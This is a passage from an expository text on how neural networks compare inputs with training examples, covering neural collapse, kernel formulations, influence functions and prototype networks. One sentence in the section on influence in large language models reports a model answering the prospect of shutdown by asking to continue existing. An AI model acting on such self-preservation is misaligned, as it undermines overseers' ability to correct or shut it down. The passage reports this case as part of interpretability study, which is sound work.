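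An Vo and colleagues tested a different shortcut in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). They altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count. The models averaged about 17 percent correct across seven kinds of picture, often giving the usual number instead of the one shown. Stronger models have since replaced them, so current systems may score differently. The method remains useful because a model can give the correct answer for an unaltered picture by remembering it instead of counting.

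The problem has persisted in medical imaging. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, cites shortcuts as a major reason a review one year into the COVID-19 pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray models. It also says more data doesn't necessarily help. If all the new X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and all those of healthy patients from another, a larger collection only makes the shortcut easier to learn.

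Some researchers now search the data for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one irrelevant difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can use that difference to separate the X-rays with COVID-19 from the others, a diagnostic network could too. These detectors found differences in both sharpness and contrast in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. They can only find differences that somebody thought to look for, so they would have missed the blue strips beside the aeroplanes.

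## In what sense a trained network compares an input with its examples

People often explain a network's answer by saying that the input resembles examples from its training. For a perceptron this is literally true, because its score is a weighted sum of the input's overlaps with examples it once got wrong. A deep network changes its representations throughout training, so it is less obvious what it compares with what. Some proofs show that it compares an input with one pattern per class, and others that it compares it with every training example. The proofs hold under different conditions, and some reveal much more about a decision than others.

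### Neural collapse

The last layer of nearly every classifier matches templates. If h is the representation in the last hidden layer, the score of class c is

w_c · h + b_c

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) found that long training makes the template w_c resemble typical members of its class, which this formula alone doesn't guarantee.

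They kept training networks that already classified practically all their training images correctly. Training can still reduce the loss (the measure of error) at this stage, because softmax never gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. As the loss fell, the last layer developed four properties, which they called neural collapse:

1. The representations of all training images of a class shrink towards a single point, the class average μ_c.
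2. Measured from the overall average μ_G, the class averages become equally long and equally spread out. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible. (The cosine is the dot product of two lists divided by both their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions.)
3. Each template w_c comes to point in the direction of μ_c − μ_G, and the ratio of their lengths becomes the same for every class.
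4. The network chooses the class whose average is nearest to h.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three designs on seven collections of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Every class had the same number of images. As training continued, the representations within each class drew together, the angles became more equal, and the templates moved closer to the class averages. The share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-average rule approached zero.

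The fourth property follows from the second and third. Let z = h − μ_G and m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The squared distance between them is

‖z − m_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z · m_c + ‖m_c‖²

The first term is the same for every class. If the averages are equally long, the last term is also the same, so the class with the smallest distance is the one with the largest dot product z · m_c. The network makes the same choice if its templates are proportional to m_c and its constants b_c correct for the shift by μ_G.

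Suppose the representation has two neurons, the cat average is (4, 1) and the dog average is (0, 1). The overall average is (2, 1), so m is (2, 0) for cats and (−2, 0) for dogs. A new photograph with h = (3, 3) has z = (1, 2). Its dot products are 2 for cat and −2 for dog, and its squared distances are 5 and 13, so both rules give "cat". The rules can disagree when the templates have different lengths. If the templates were (6, 0) and (1, 0), with no constants, an input at (2, 0) would have scores of 12 and 2. It would be assigned to the first class, although it is closer to the second template.

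The network compares the input with averages, not with individual examples. After complete collapse, all the training cats have the same representation, so we can't use the last layer to single out one of them as the reason for an answer.

### How far collapse goes

In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurements separately for training images and new images. The training images usually collapsed, but the new ones stayed spread out around their class averages in every experiment. This is consistent with the earlier result on test images, because the algebra holds for any h, however far it lies from an average. But collapse on the training images doesn't explain why a new cat image lands closer to the cat average than to the dog average. Hui and colleagues pointed out that a network could collapse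 perfectly on its training images and still give random answers to all others.

Collapse also discards information. In one experiment, a network first learned to separate animals from objects and was then retrained to distinguish eight classes, such as cats, frogs and ships. The more the representations of the training images had collapsed in the first task, the less accurate the network was in the second. If all animals have nearly the same representation, the network has little information left for telling a cat from a frog.

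The pattern is weaker under other training conditions. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that on ImageNet the spread within a class was still about a third the size of the class average, partly because the training used altered copies of the images, a practice Papyan and colleagues had avoided. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains how a network can reduce its loss without collapsing. Doubling the representations and halving the templates leaves every score unchanged but lowers the usual penalty on large template weights. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* cites earlier measurements to argue that the representations in deep networks don't support the hypothesis at all. *CÆNL* (2026), by contrast, cites a proof of approximate collapse for certain image networks and transformers, the type of network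 behind language models. It also warns that a small spread within classes doesn't by itself establish the other three properties.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examined hundreds of language models, whose classes are the possible next tokens, and found that signs of collapse increase with size and training. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, disputes that language models are approaching full collapse. In 13 of the 14 models he measured, 79 to 91 percent of the variation in the representations was between contexts followed by the same token. This share did not shrink consistently as the models grew. He argues that the variation stores information about the context. For example, two sentences may both continue with "Paris" but differ in how likely "London" was, and a model cannot express that difference if it represents both sentences identically. He also proved a lower limit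 on the variation for categories of two tokens.

Abrahao also found a flaw in a common test of the second property, one he had used himself. Points measured from their average position add up to zero. If C points are all equally far from that position, the average cosine between pairs is therefore exactly −1/(C − 1), however the points are arranged. Measured from the centre of a square, for example, each corner is at right angles to two others and directly opposite the third. The cosines of 0, 0 and −1 average −1/3, the same as for four perfectly spread points, although the angles are not equal. This criticism does not apply to the evidence from 2020, because Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the individual angles varied.

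### Templates that change with the input

Neural collapse describes templates for a network's internal representations, so a person cannot compare them directly with a photograph. A network whose neurons output max(0, s) also applies templates to the input itself. Within a region of inputs where no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a single linear formula, whose weights serve as the template. Different regions have different templates.

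The earlier network A, which solves exclusive-or, shows this. If x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, only the first hidden neuron is on, the output is x₁ + x₂, and the template is (1, 1). If the sum exceeds 1, both neurons are on, the output is 2 − x₁ − x₂, and the template is (−1, −1). The input therefore determines which template it is scored against.

*The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses these local formulas to look for features. For each region, it adds up the templates of all the outputs and calls the result a centroid, though this is not an average of examples. With a single output, as in network A, the centroid is just the gradient. The paper hypothesizes that a network's features correspond to directions among these centroids. Most researchers look for directions among the activations instead, but activations can contain information that no later layer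 uses, while a centroid reflects only what changes the output. In an image network trained on ImageNet, the centroids for pictures of different textures separated along different directions.

Adding up the templates can hide information. Softmax probabilities always total 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the centroid is zero for every input. The method therefore has to use the scores before softmax or the outputs of an earlier layer. Its results describe what the network responds to near an input, but don't connect that response to any training example.

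### The output as a sum over training examples

A kernel machine makes that connection explicit. It computes

f(x) = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

where the kernel K returns a number for how similar the new input x is to a stored example, and the coefficient aᵢ fixes how much that example counts. The perceptron is the case in which K is the dot product. With a kernel that falls off with distance, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) notes, the closest examples are the ones responsible for the answer, which makes the method easy to interpret.

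In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) derived a formula of this kind for deep networks. Gradient descent means training a network by adjusting its weights slightly after each backward pass.

1. Let y(x) be the output for input x, and let g(x) list the rates at which y(x) changes with each weight. This is a gradient with respect to the weights, whereas a heat map uses the gradient with respect to the pixels.
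2. Let L′ᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with the output for training example i. It is negative if that output is too low. One training step of size ε changes the weights by −ε(L′₁g(x₁) + … + L′ₙg(xₙ)).
3. This also changes the output for any other input x. The change is approximately the dot product of g(x) with the change in the weights, or −ε(L′₁ g(x) · g(x₁) + … + L′ₙ g(x) · g(xₙ)).
4. Adding up all the steps, and letting them become very small, gives

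y(x) = y₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt, where K_t(x, xᵢ) = g(x) · g(xᵢ) at time t

Here y₀(x) is the output before training. Domingos called the total similarity over the course of training, ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt, the path kernel K(x, xᵢ). Dividing and multiplying each term by it gives

y(x) = y₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where aᵢ is the average of −L′ᵢ over training, weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ).

Two inputs count as similar here if adjusting the weights to raise the output for one also raises it for the other, even if they look quite different. In a linear model, g(x) is x itself, so the path kernel reduces to the dot product, as in the perceptron. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, and that this makes the weights much easier to interpret.

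### Whether this makes a network a kernel machine

The main objection is that the coefficient aᵢ depends on the input x being classified, because the weights in its average contain x. Training might, for instance, push up the output for one example with strength 1 in an early period and 0.1 in an equally long late period.

| | Similarity to the example, early | Similarity, late | Path kernel | Effect of the example on the output | Coefficient |
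|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.1 | 0.775 |
| Input B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.325 |

Both inputs have the same total similarity to the example, yet the example affects A more than twice as much as B. In an ordinary kernel machine, the effects would be equal. Domingos acknowledged in a remark after his proof that the coefficients and the starting term depend on the input x.

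*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) defines a kernel machine so that its coefficients cannot depend on the input x. Some such condition is necessary. If the coefficients could depend on x in any way, almost any function f would qualify, since one could set a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x₁) and the other coefficients to zero. Domingos's formula avoids this problem because it specifies the coefficients. But a list of the examples with the highest path kernels may leave out some that mattered more.

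Bell and colleagues also removed the assumption of very small steps by holding the training gradients fixed during each step and averaging the new input's gradient along the step. The result is an exact sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, with coefficients that don't depend on the new input. This requires the network to give every input the same output before training, which they arranged by starting the last layer's weights at zero. It also requires the kernel to treat training examples differently from new inputs, even if the two are identical.

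For classifiers with the usual loss, all the steps can be combined into a single kernel machine by including softmax and a logarithm in the function being analysed. This makes the coefficients constant and moves the information about how wrong the network was at each stage into the kernel.

In practice, trainers use a random batch of examples at each step and often an optimiser such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's formula to these methods. The extended formula gives the expected output, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the step size. It requires smooth activation functions, which excludes networks whose neurons output max(0, s), such as AlexNet.

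These formulas show that training examples affect an output only through gradients, and they give the size of that effect. They don't describe what the finished network does when it receives an input, because they require the training examples and the network's earlier weights, and the finished network has access to neither. They also don't explain why two inputs have similar gradients. If a photograph's most similar training examples all show horses, the similarity might come from the animals or from a copyright tag on the images.

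### Similarity that stays fixed and similarity that training changes

The objection about the coefficients no longer applies if K_t stays constant during training. It then comes out of the integral, and each coefficient depends only on the errors made on its own example. Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that, under suitable starting conditions, K_t becomes constant as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide. With so many weights, correcting the output takes only a tiny change in each, so the gradients stay practically the same. This fixed similarity measure is called the neural tangent kernel, and the network's design determines it before training begins.

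If such a network starts with outputs of zero and is trained to convergence on squared error, its coefficients are the ones that reproduce the training labels. Suppose that two examples have labels 1 and −1, a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other. The coefficients are then 2 and −2, because 2 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first example and 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = −1 for the second. A new input with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 to these examples gets an output of 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the output comes entirely from comparing the input with the examples.

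The comparison becomes even simpler when the training images are heavily corrupted. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced a random share of the pixels in every training image with noise and left the labels and test images unchanged. With 80 percent of the pixels replaced, their networks still classified about 70 percent or more of the test images correctly in each of three collections. They proved that, with very heavy noise, an infinitely wide network scores each class by the dot product of the new image with the average clean image of that class, after subtracting the overall average, plus random fluctuations. This is the same rule as in neural collapse, applied to pixels. Networks of ordinary size matched the rule's accuracy at about 90 percent noise.

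Comparing an input with every example can amount to comparing it with averages. Tang and Zhu (2018), in *Classifying Network Data with Deep Kernel Machines*, show this for a kernel machine that subtracts an input's average similarity to one class from its average similarity to another. With the right threshold, this gives the same decisions as choosing the nearer class average in the space that the kernel defines, because the average of an input's dot products with a class's examples equals its dot product with the class average.

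Networks of finite width change their kernels during training, and a very small one shows how. Let

y = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

with all four weights starting at 0.1. Its gradient kernel is

K_t(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x′₁ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x′₂

so both input features count equally at first, with a factor of 0.02 each. Now train it on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), which both need the output 1. Training raises u₁ and v₁ to about 1 and hardly changes u₂ and v₂. The factor for the first input feature is now about 2, roughly a hundred times the factor for the second. The network has learned that inputs which agree in the first feature are alike.

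Domingos thought his result cast doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations, because gradient descent only selects features from those the network's design makes available. Judging by the small network, this selection seems to be a large part of what people mean by learning a representation. Guo and colleagues report that the best networks substantially outperform their fixed-kernel counterparts. In their experiments on simple examples, the kernel changed during training until it reflected the classes. A theory with a fixed kernel therefore leaves out something that practical networks depend on.

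### Similarity in present-day systems

Some systems are designed to make comparisons. CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, was trained on 400 million pictures with captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training raises the cosine between the two lists when the picture and caption match and lowers it when they don't. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one with the highest cosine to the photograph.

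CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned factor, about 100 in the released models, before it applies softmax. Cosines of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat" become scores of 28 and 24, which gives "dog" a probability of 0.98. Small differences in similarity can produce confident answers. Radford and colleagues reported 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labelled photographs. CLIP compares the photograph with a description of each class, so a user can add a class without supplying pictures of it.

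Language models use similarity at two points. One is attention, the central operation of the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Attention works like a lookup. For each token in the text, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it can draw on, divides by the square root of the key's length and applies softmax to get weights. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. With only two tokens, scaled scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

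Attention resembles a kernel machine, but the stored items are tokens in the current text, not training examples. If a user puts labelled examples in the prompt, attention can compare a new case with them directly.

Language models also use similarity in the last layer, which compares the final representation with one list of weights per token, as *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (2024) describes. In both attention and the last layer, the dot product is only the final comparison. Earlier layers produce the representations used in it, and they may have computed something that has little to do with resemblance.

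### A network that adds by trigonometry

The clearest example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the rest. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

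Addition with remainders works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is an angle of 270 degrees and 5 is 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, or 2 o'clock. The trained network represents a number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), where ω is a whole number of turns divided by 113. It combines two numbers by the identities

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

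sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

and scores each possible answer c by

cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc) = cos(ω(a + b − c))

The score is largest when c is the correct remainder. With one turn spread over 113 numbers, the answers on either side would still score 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five different values of ω, which are all high only for the correct answer. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Removing the five frequencies ruined the network's answers, while removing the others did no harm.

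The last step is again template matching, since each answer c has a template made of cosines and sines. Kernel formulas like Domingos's can also express the output, at least approximately, as a sum over the training pairs. But we can't use these formulas to tell when the network stopped memorising and started to add, because they hold for any training by gradient descent, including the early stage when this network got its training pairs right and the others wrong.

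Similarity between the raw inputs doesn't explain the answers either. The pair 9 and 5 shares a number with 9 and 6, which has a different answer, and none with 10 and 4, which has the same answer. In the learned representation, the pair 9 and 5 lies close to 10 and 4, but only because the network has already added the numbers.

A defender of the kernel view could reply that a kernel machine can learn this task too. In 2024, Neil Mallinar and colleagues taught kernel machines arithmetic with remainders by repeatedly adjusting the kernel to the task, and these machines also went from failure to perfect accuracy on new pairs. Comparing inputs with examples can therefore solve the problem, but the kernel itself then needs explaining. A list of similar examples for 9 and 5 would correctly include 10 and 4, and 8 and 6, but explaining how the network recognises them as similar would still require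 the trigonometry.

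## Explaining a decision by similar examples

Another way to explain a classification is to point to cases that resemble the input. Some methods start from a trained network and estimate which training examples its answer depended on. Others require a network built to classify each input by comparing it with a small set of stored cases.

### Influence functions

The influence of a training example on a prediction is the change in that prediction if someone removed the example and trained the network again. Measuring this directly would take one training run per example, or 1.2 million runs for AlexNet's photographs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut that statisticians had developed for linear models in the 1970s and 1980s. Let L(z) be the loss on training example z, n the number of training examples, and ∇ the gradient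 with respect to the weights. Removing z changes the loss on a test input by approximately

(1/n) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive result means that the network would do worse without z, so z helped. Each factor has its own job:

- ∇L(z) describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example pulls on the weights. It is close to zero for an example that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence. Outliers and wrongly labelled examples have large gradients and can dominate.
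- H, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, magnifies changes in directions that the other examples hardly constrain.
- ∇L(z_test) converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test input.

For example, suppose a linear model has two weights and its loss is half the squared error. Of its 100 training examples, 80 have the input (1, 0) and 20 have the input (0, 1). H then contains 0.8 for the first weight, 0.2 for the second and zeros elsewhere. Suppose also that one example of each kind has a label 1 higher than the model's output. The formula estimates that removing the common one lowers the first weight by 1/(100 × 0.8) = 0.0125, and removing the rare one lowers the second weight by 1/(100 × 0.2) = 0.05. The exact changes are 0.0127 and 0.0526. Removing the rare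 example has about four times the effect because fewer other examples determine its weight.

A training example's influence on a prediction differs from its resemblance to the input. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. If the influence calculation left out H, the Hessian of the training loss, every 7 in the training set would therefore count as helpful for recognising a new 7. With H included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

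### What influential examples revealed

Koh and Liang also compared two classifiers that separated dogs from fish, each trained on 900 photographs per class. One was a kernel machine that treated images as less similar the more their pixels differed. The other was the image network Inception, with only its last layer retrained. Both correctly classified the same photograph of a clownfish. In the kernel machine, the training photographs of fish with the most similar pixels mostly helped this classification, and those of dogs mostly harmed it. In the network, a training photograph's influence had much less to do with pixel similarity, and some of the most helpful photographs showed dogs. A photograph of a dog can help the network recognise a fish by sharpening the boundary between the classes, but few people would accept it as a reason for calling something a fish.

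Influence was easier to interpret in a test where the training data had a deliberate flaw. Koh and Liang trained a linear model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the 21 children who had not returned, so 3 of the remaining 4 had, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to identify from the weights, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

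### Tests against retraining

The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Linear models can meet these conditions, but deep networks generally don't. Koh and Liang nevertheless found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a convolutional network with 2,616 weights. To measure the actual changes, they removed one example at a time and continued training from the existing weights.

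In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi repeated this test on larger networks. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence and compared the estimated order with the order after retraining. The table shows the rank correlation between the two orders for handwritten digits. It is 1 if the orders agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

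| Network | Test image with the highest loss | Test image with a median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

These networks were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. For a tiny network that classifies irises, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. The correlation was often higher on CIFAR-10 than on the digits, but it was only 0.09 for ResNet-50 on an image with a median loss.

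On ImageNet the correlations stayed below 0.15, though this may be due as much to the retraining as to the formula. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more rounds on all the photographs, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.68. Removing one of the 1.2 million photographs could easily change the loss by less than that. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined these experiments and suggested that the validation procedures may cause some of the apparent fragility.

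Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, gave a more specific reply. They traced most of the disagreement to three differences between the formula and retraining:

1. A network that starts again from its initial weights may settle on a different solution, whereas the formula considers only small changes to the existing one.
2. H often has no inverse in a deep network, so programs add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This has the effect of holding the new weights close to the old ones.
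3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Retraining then also shows what further training would have done, which has nothing to do with the removed example.

The remaining disagreement came from approximations in the calculation and was at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula accurately estimates another quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ is the list of trained weights, the PBRF is the list θ that minimises

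(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where D measures how far the network's output for training input xᵢ has moved from its present value. In other words, the trained network changes just enough to do worse on z, while its other outputs and its weights stay as close as possible to what they were. The table gives the rank correlation between influence estimates and three possible standards, again for handwritten digits.

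| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues deleted only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are rough, but the difference between the columns is clear. The estimates are useful for finding mislabelled examples, because a network can usually do worse on a wrong label without doing much worse on other examples. But a patient can't use them to find out whether a diagnosis would have been different if the hospital had never collected a certain X-ray.

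The estimates can also be unstable when the test input changes. The 2017 paper *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* points out that ∇L(z_test) depends on every pixel of the test image, so tiny coordinated changes to the pixels can alter the training examples' scores, just as they alter a network's answer in adversarial examples.

### TracIn and TRAK

Removing a training example is a poor test of its influence when the training set contains near copies of it. Removing one of two identical photographs may not change the decision, even if removing both would. The same problem arises with the OR rule when only one of its two features is covered.

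Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoided removal altogether. Their method, TracIn, follows a training run and credits each example with the changes in test loss that occurred when the network trained on it. Each change is approximately the step size η times the dot product of two gradients, the same similarity as in the path kernel. Adding up the steps that used z gives

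TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ_t η_t ∇L(z) · ∇L(z_test), with both gradients taken at step t

If training uses one example at a time, the exact changes in test loss from each example add up to the total fall in test loss during training. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore calls TracIn the integrated gradients of training examples. In practice, developers save the weights only occasionally, so the program computes the gradients at these checkpoints and adds them up.

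Pruthi and colleagues gave a tenth of the photographs in CIFAR-10 wrong labels, then used TracIn and influence functions to rank every photograph by its influence on the network's loss on that same photograph. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled photographs, compared with less than half for influence functions. TracIn found more mislabelled deer and frogs with an early checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) and more mislabelled trucks with a later one, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

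*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn can give too much credit to unusual examples with very large gradients. Using the cosine between the gradients removes the effect of their lengths, but the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss.

*TRAK* (2023) estimates the effect of leaving out whole groups of examples, which is easier to check because the effect is larger. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained weights, with each example's gradient in place of its input. It compresses these gradients with a random projection, applies a version of the influence formula to the resulting linear model, and averages the scores over several separately trained networks to reduce the effect of random starting weights. To test the scores, the researchers trained many networks on random subsets of the data and checked how well the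 scores predicted those networks' outputs. They applied the method to image networks, language models and CLIP. The accuracy of the scores depends on how well the linear model approximates the real network.

### Influence in large language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. It approximated H with a simpler table that a computer can invert in blocks, and it estimated the PBRF because nobody could retrain such a model once for every text.

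In smaller models, the most influential texts often just shared words with the model's answer, while in the largest model they were more often related in meaning. For example, when a model responded to the prospect of being shut down by asking to continue existing, the top texts for a model with 810 million weights contained similar phrases but were otherwise irrelevant. Those for the largest model dealt with themes such as survival. In larger models, texts in one language also had more influence on answers in another. But influence fell almost to zero when a text mentioned the same things in the opposite order, with the answer before the question.

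In work presented in 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the same approach to models with 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems they usually didn't, but many showed how to solve that kind of problem, for example with a formula or code, and the same document often influenced the answers to several such problems. This suggests that the models had learned procedures, though this is hard to confirm without retraining them on data that lacks those documents.

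In other work from 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom reduced the approximation error with MAGIC, a method that calculates how an output depends on the weight given to each training example throughout the training run. Its predictions closely matched the results of retraining, but it has to work backwards through the run for each output to be explained, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

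The older formula is still in use, although the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that its original form performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a better foundation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies the corrected formula to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers to its activations. The formula sets each example's weight in calculating that list, and the correction by H gives more weight to examples that affect the intended concept than to those that disturb the model in general.

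### Networks with built-in prototypes

A prototype network compares its input with stored cases as part of its calculation, whereas the methods above all work on ordinary networks. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes one built for handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each 784-pixel image to 40 numbers. The network calculates the squared distance from these numbers to each of 15 learned prototypes, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the distances. A decoder turns the prototypes back into images, so people can see what the network compares the digit with.

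Training minimises the classification error and the decoder's error together with two further terms:

R₁ = the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest encoded training image

R₂ = the average squared distance from each encoded training image to the nearest prototype

R₁ keeps prototypes close to real digits, and R₂ ensures that every digit has a prototype nearby. The network classified 99.22 percent of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. However, handwritten digits are an easy test. Prototypes that represent whole images are less suitable for photographs, where objects vary in position and pose.

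Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced prototypes for parts of images in 2019, in a network called ProtoPNet. It classifies a photograph of a bird in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the photograph into a small grid. Each cell contains a list of numbers z that represents one patch of the photograph.
2. The network compares every cell with a prototype p. If d² is the squared distance between z and p, the similarity is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small number that keeps the result finite.
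3. It keeps only the highest similarity in the grid, which shows how strongly the prototype appears anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so a user can see the original patch. Suppose there are two species with two prototypes each, ε is 0.0001, and each prototype counts only for its own species, with a weight of 1.

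| Prototype | Squared distance to the best patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, head | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Species A, wing | 1 | 0.69 |
| Species B, head | 1 | 0.69 |
| Species B, wing | 3 | 0.29 |

Species A scores 3.09 and species B scores 0.98, which gives A a probability of 0.89. A user can see that most of the difference comes from the head.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six different convolutional networks on cropped photographs of 200 bird species. It was more accurate than the ordinary versions of two networks and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary versions of the other four. In this test, using readable comparisons therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all.

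### Patches that only look similar to the network

The sum in step 4 accurately shows how the similarities produce the score. But the similarities come from a deep network that is as hard to interpret as any other. The picture of the matching patch can also mislead, because each cell of the grid may depend on a much larger area of the photograph than the patch the program displays.

Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that two patches can be close in the network's representation without looking alike to people. Deliberately constructed noise or faint traces of JPEG compression could lead ProtoPNet to match parts that had nothing in common. Someone comparing the two patches will look for a shared colour or marking and may find one, even if the network responded to the compression.

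Later designs try to bring the two kinds of similarity closer together. Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) describe several in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning*. PIPNet alters the training images to align its prototypes with more meaningful content. This can make the network ignore those alterations, but not others. LucidPPN uses separate prototypes for colour and texture, so a user can at least see which of the two produced the match. Other designs replace distance with the cosine, or let a prototype learn how much variation to accept, as the authors' own HyperPG does. These designs change how the network measures similarity, but don't by themselves make it agree with human judgement.

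Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, consider prototype networks deceptively interpretable for this reason and don't use prototypes. Their method learns 50 features from the representations of an existing image network, DINOv2, and each class uses exactly five of them. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five. One feature that sets Brewer's blackbird apart highlights the beak, which bird experts also use to identify it. The method was more accurate than an ordinary linear classifier on the same network. It also scored well on a measure of how much of the features' activation falls on the bird. But a high score doesn't show that people understand the features, and this measure has the same weakness as the boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps.

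### Breaking a similarity score into pairs

A more direct response is to ask which parts of two images make them similar. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) measures similarity as the dot product of the two images' representations, then divides this score among pairs of input features, one from each image.

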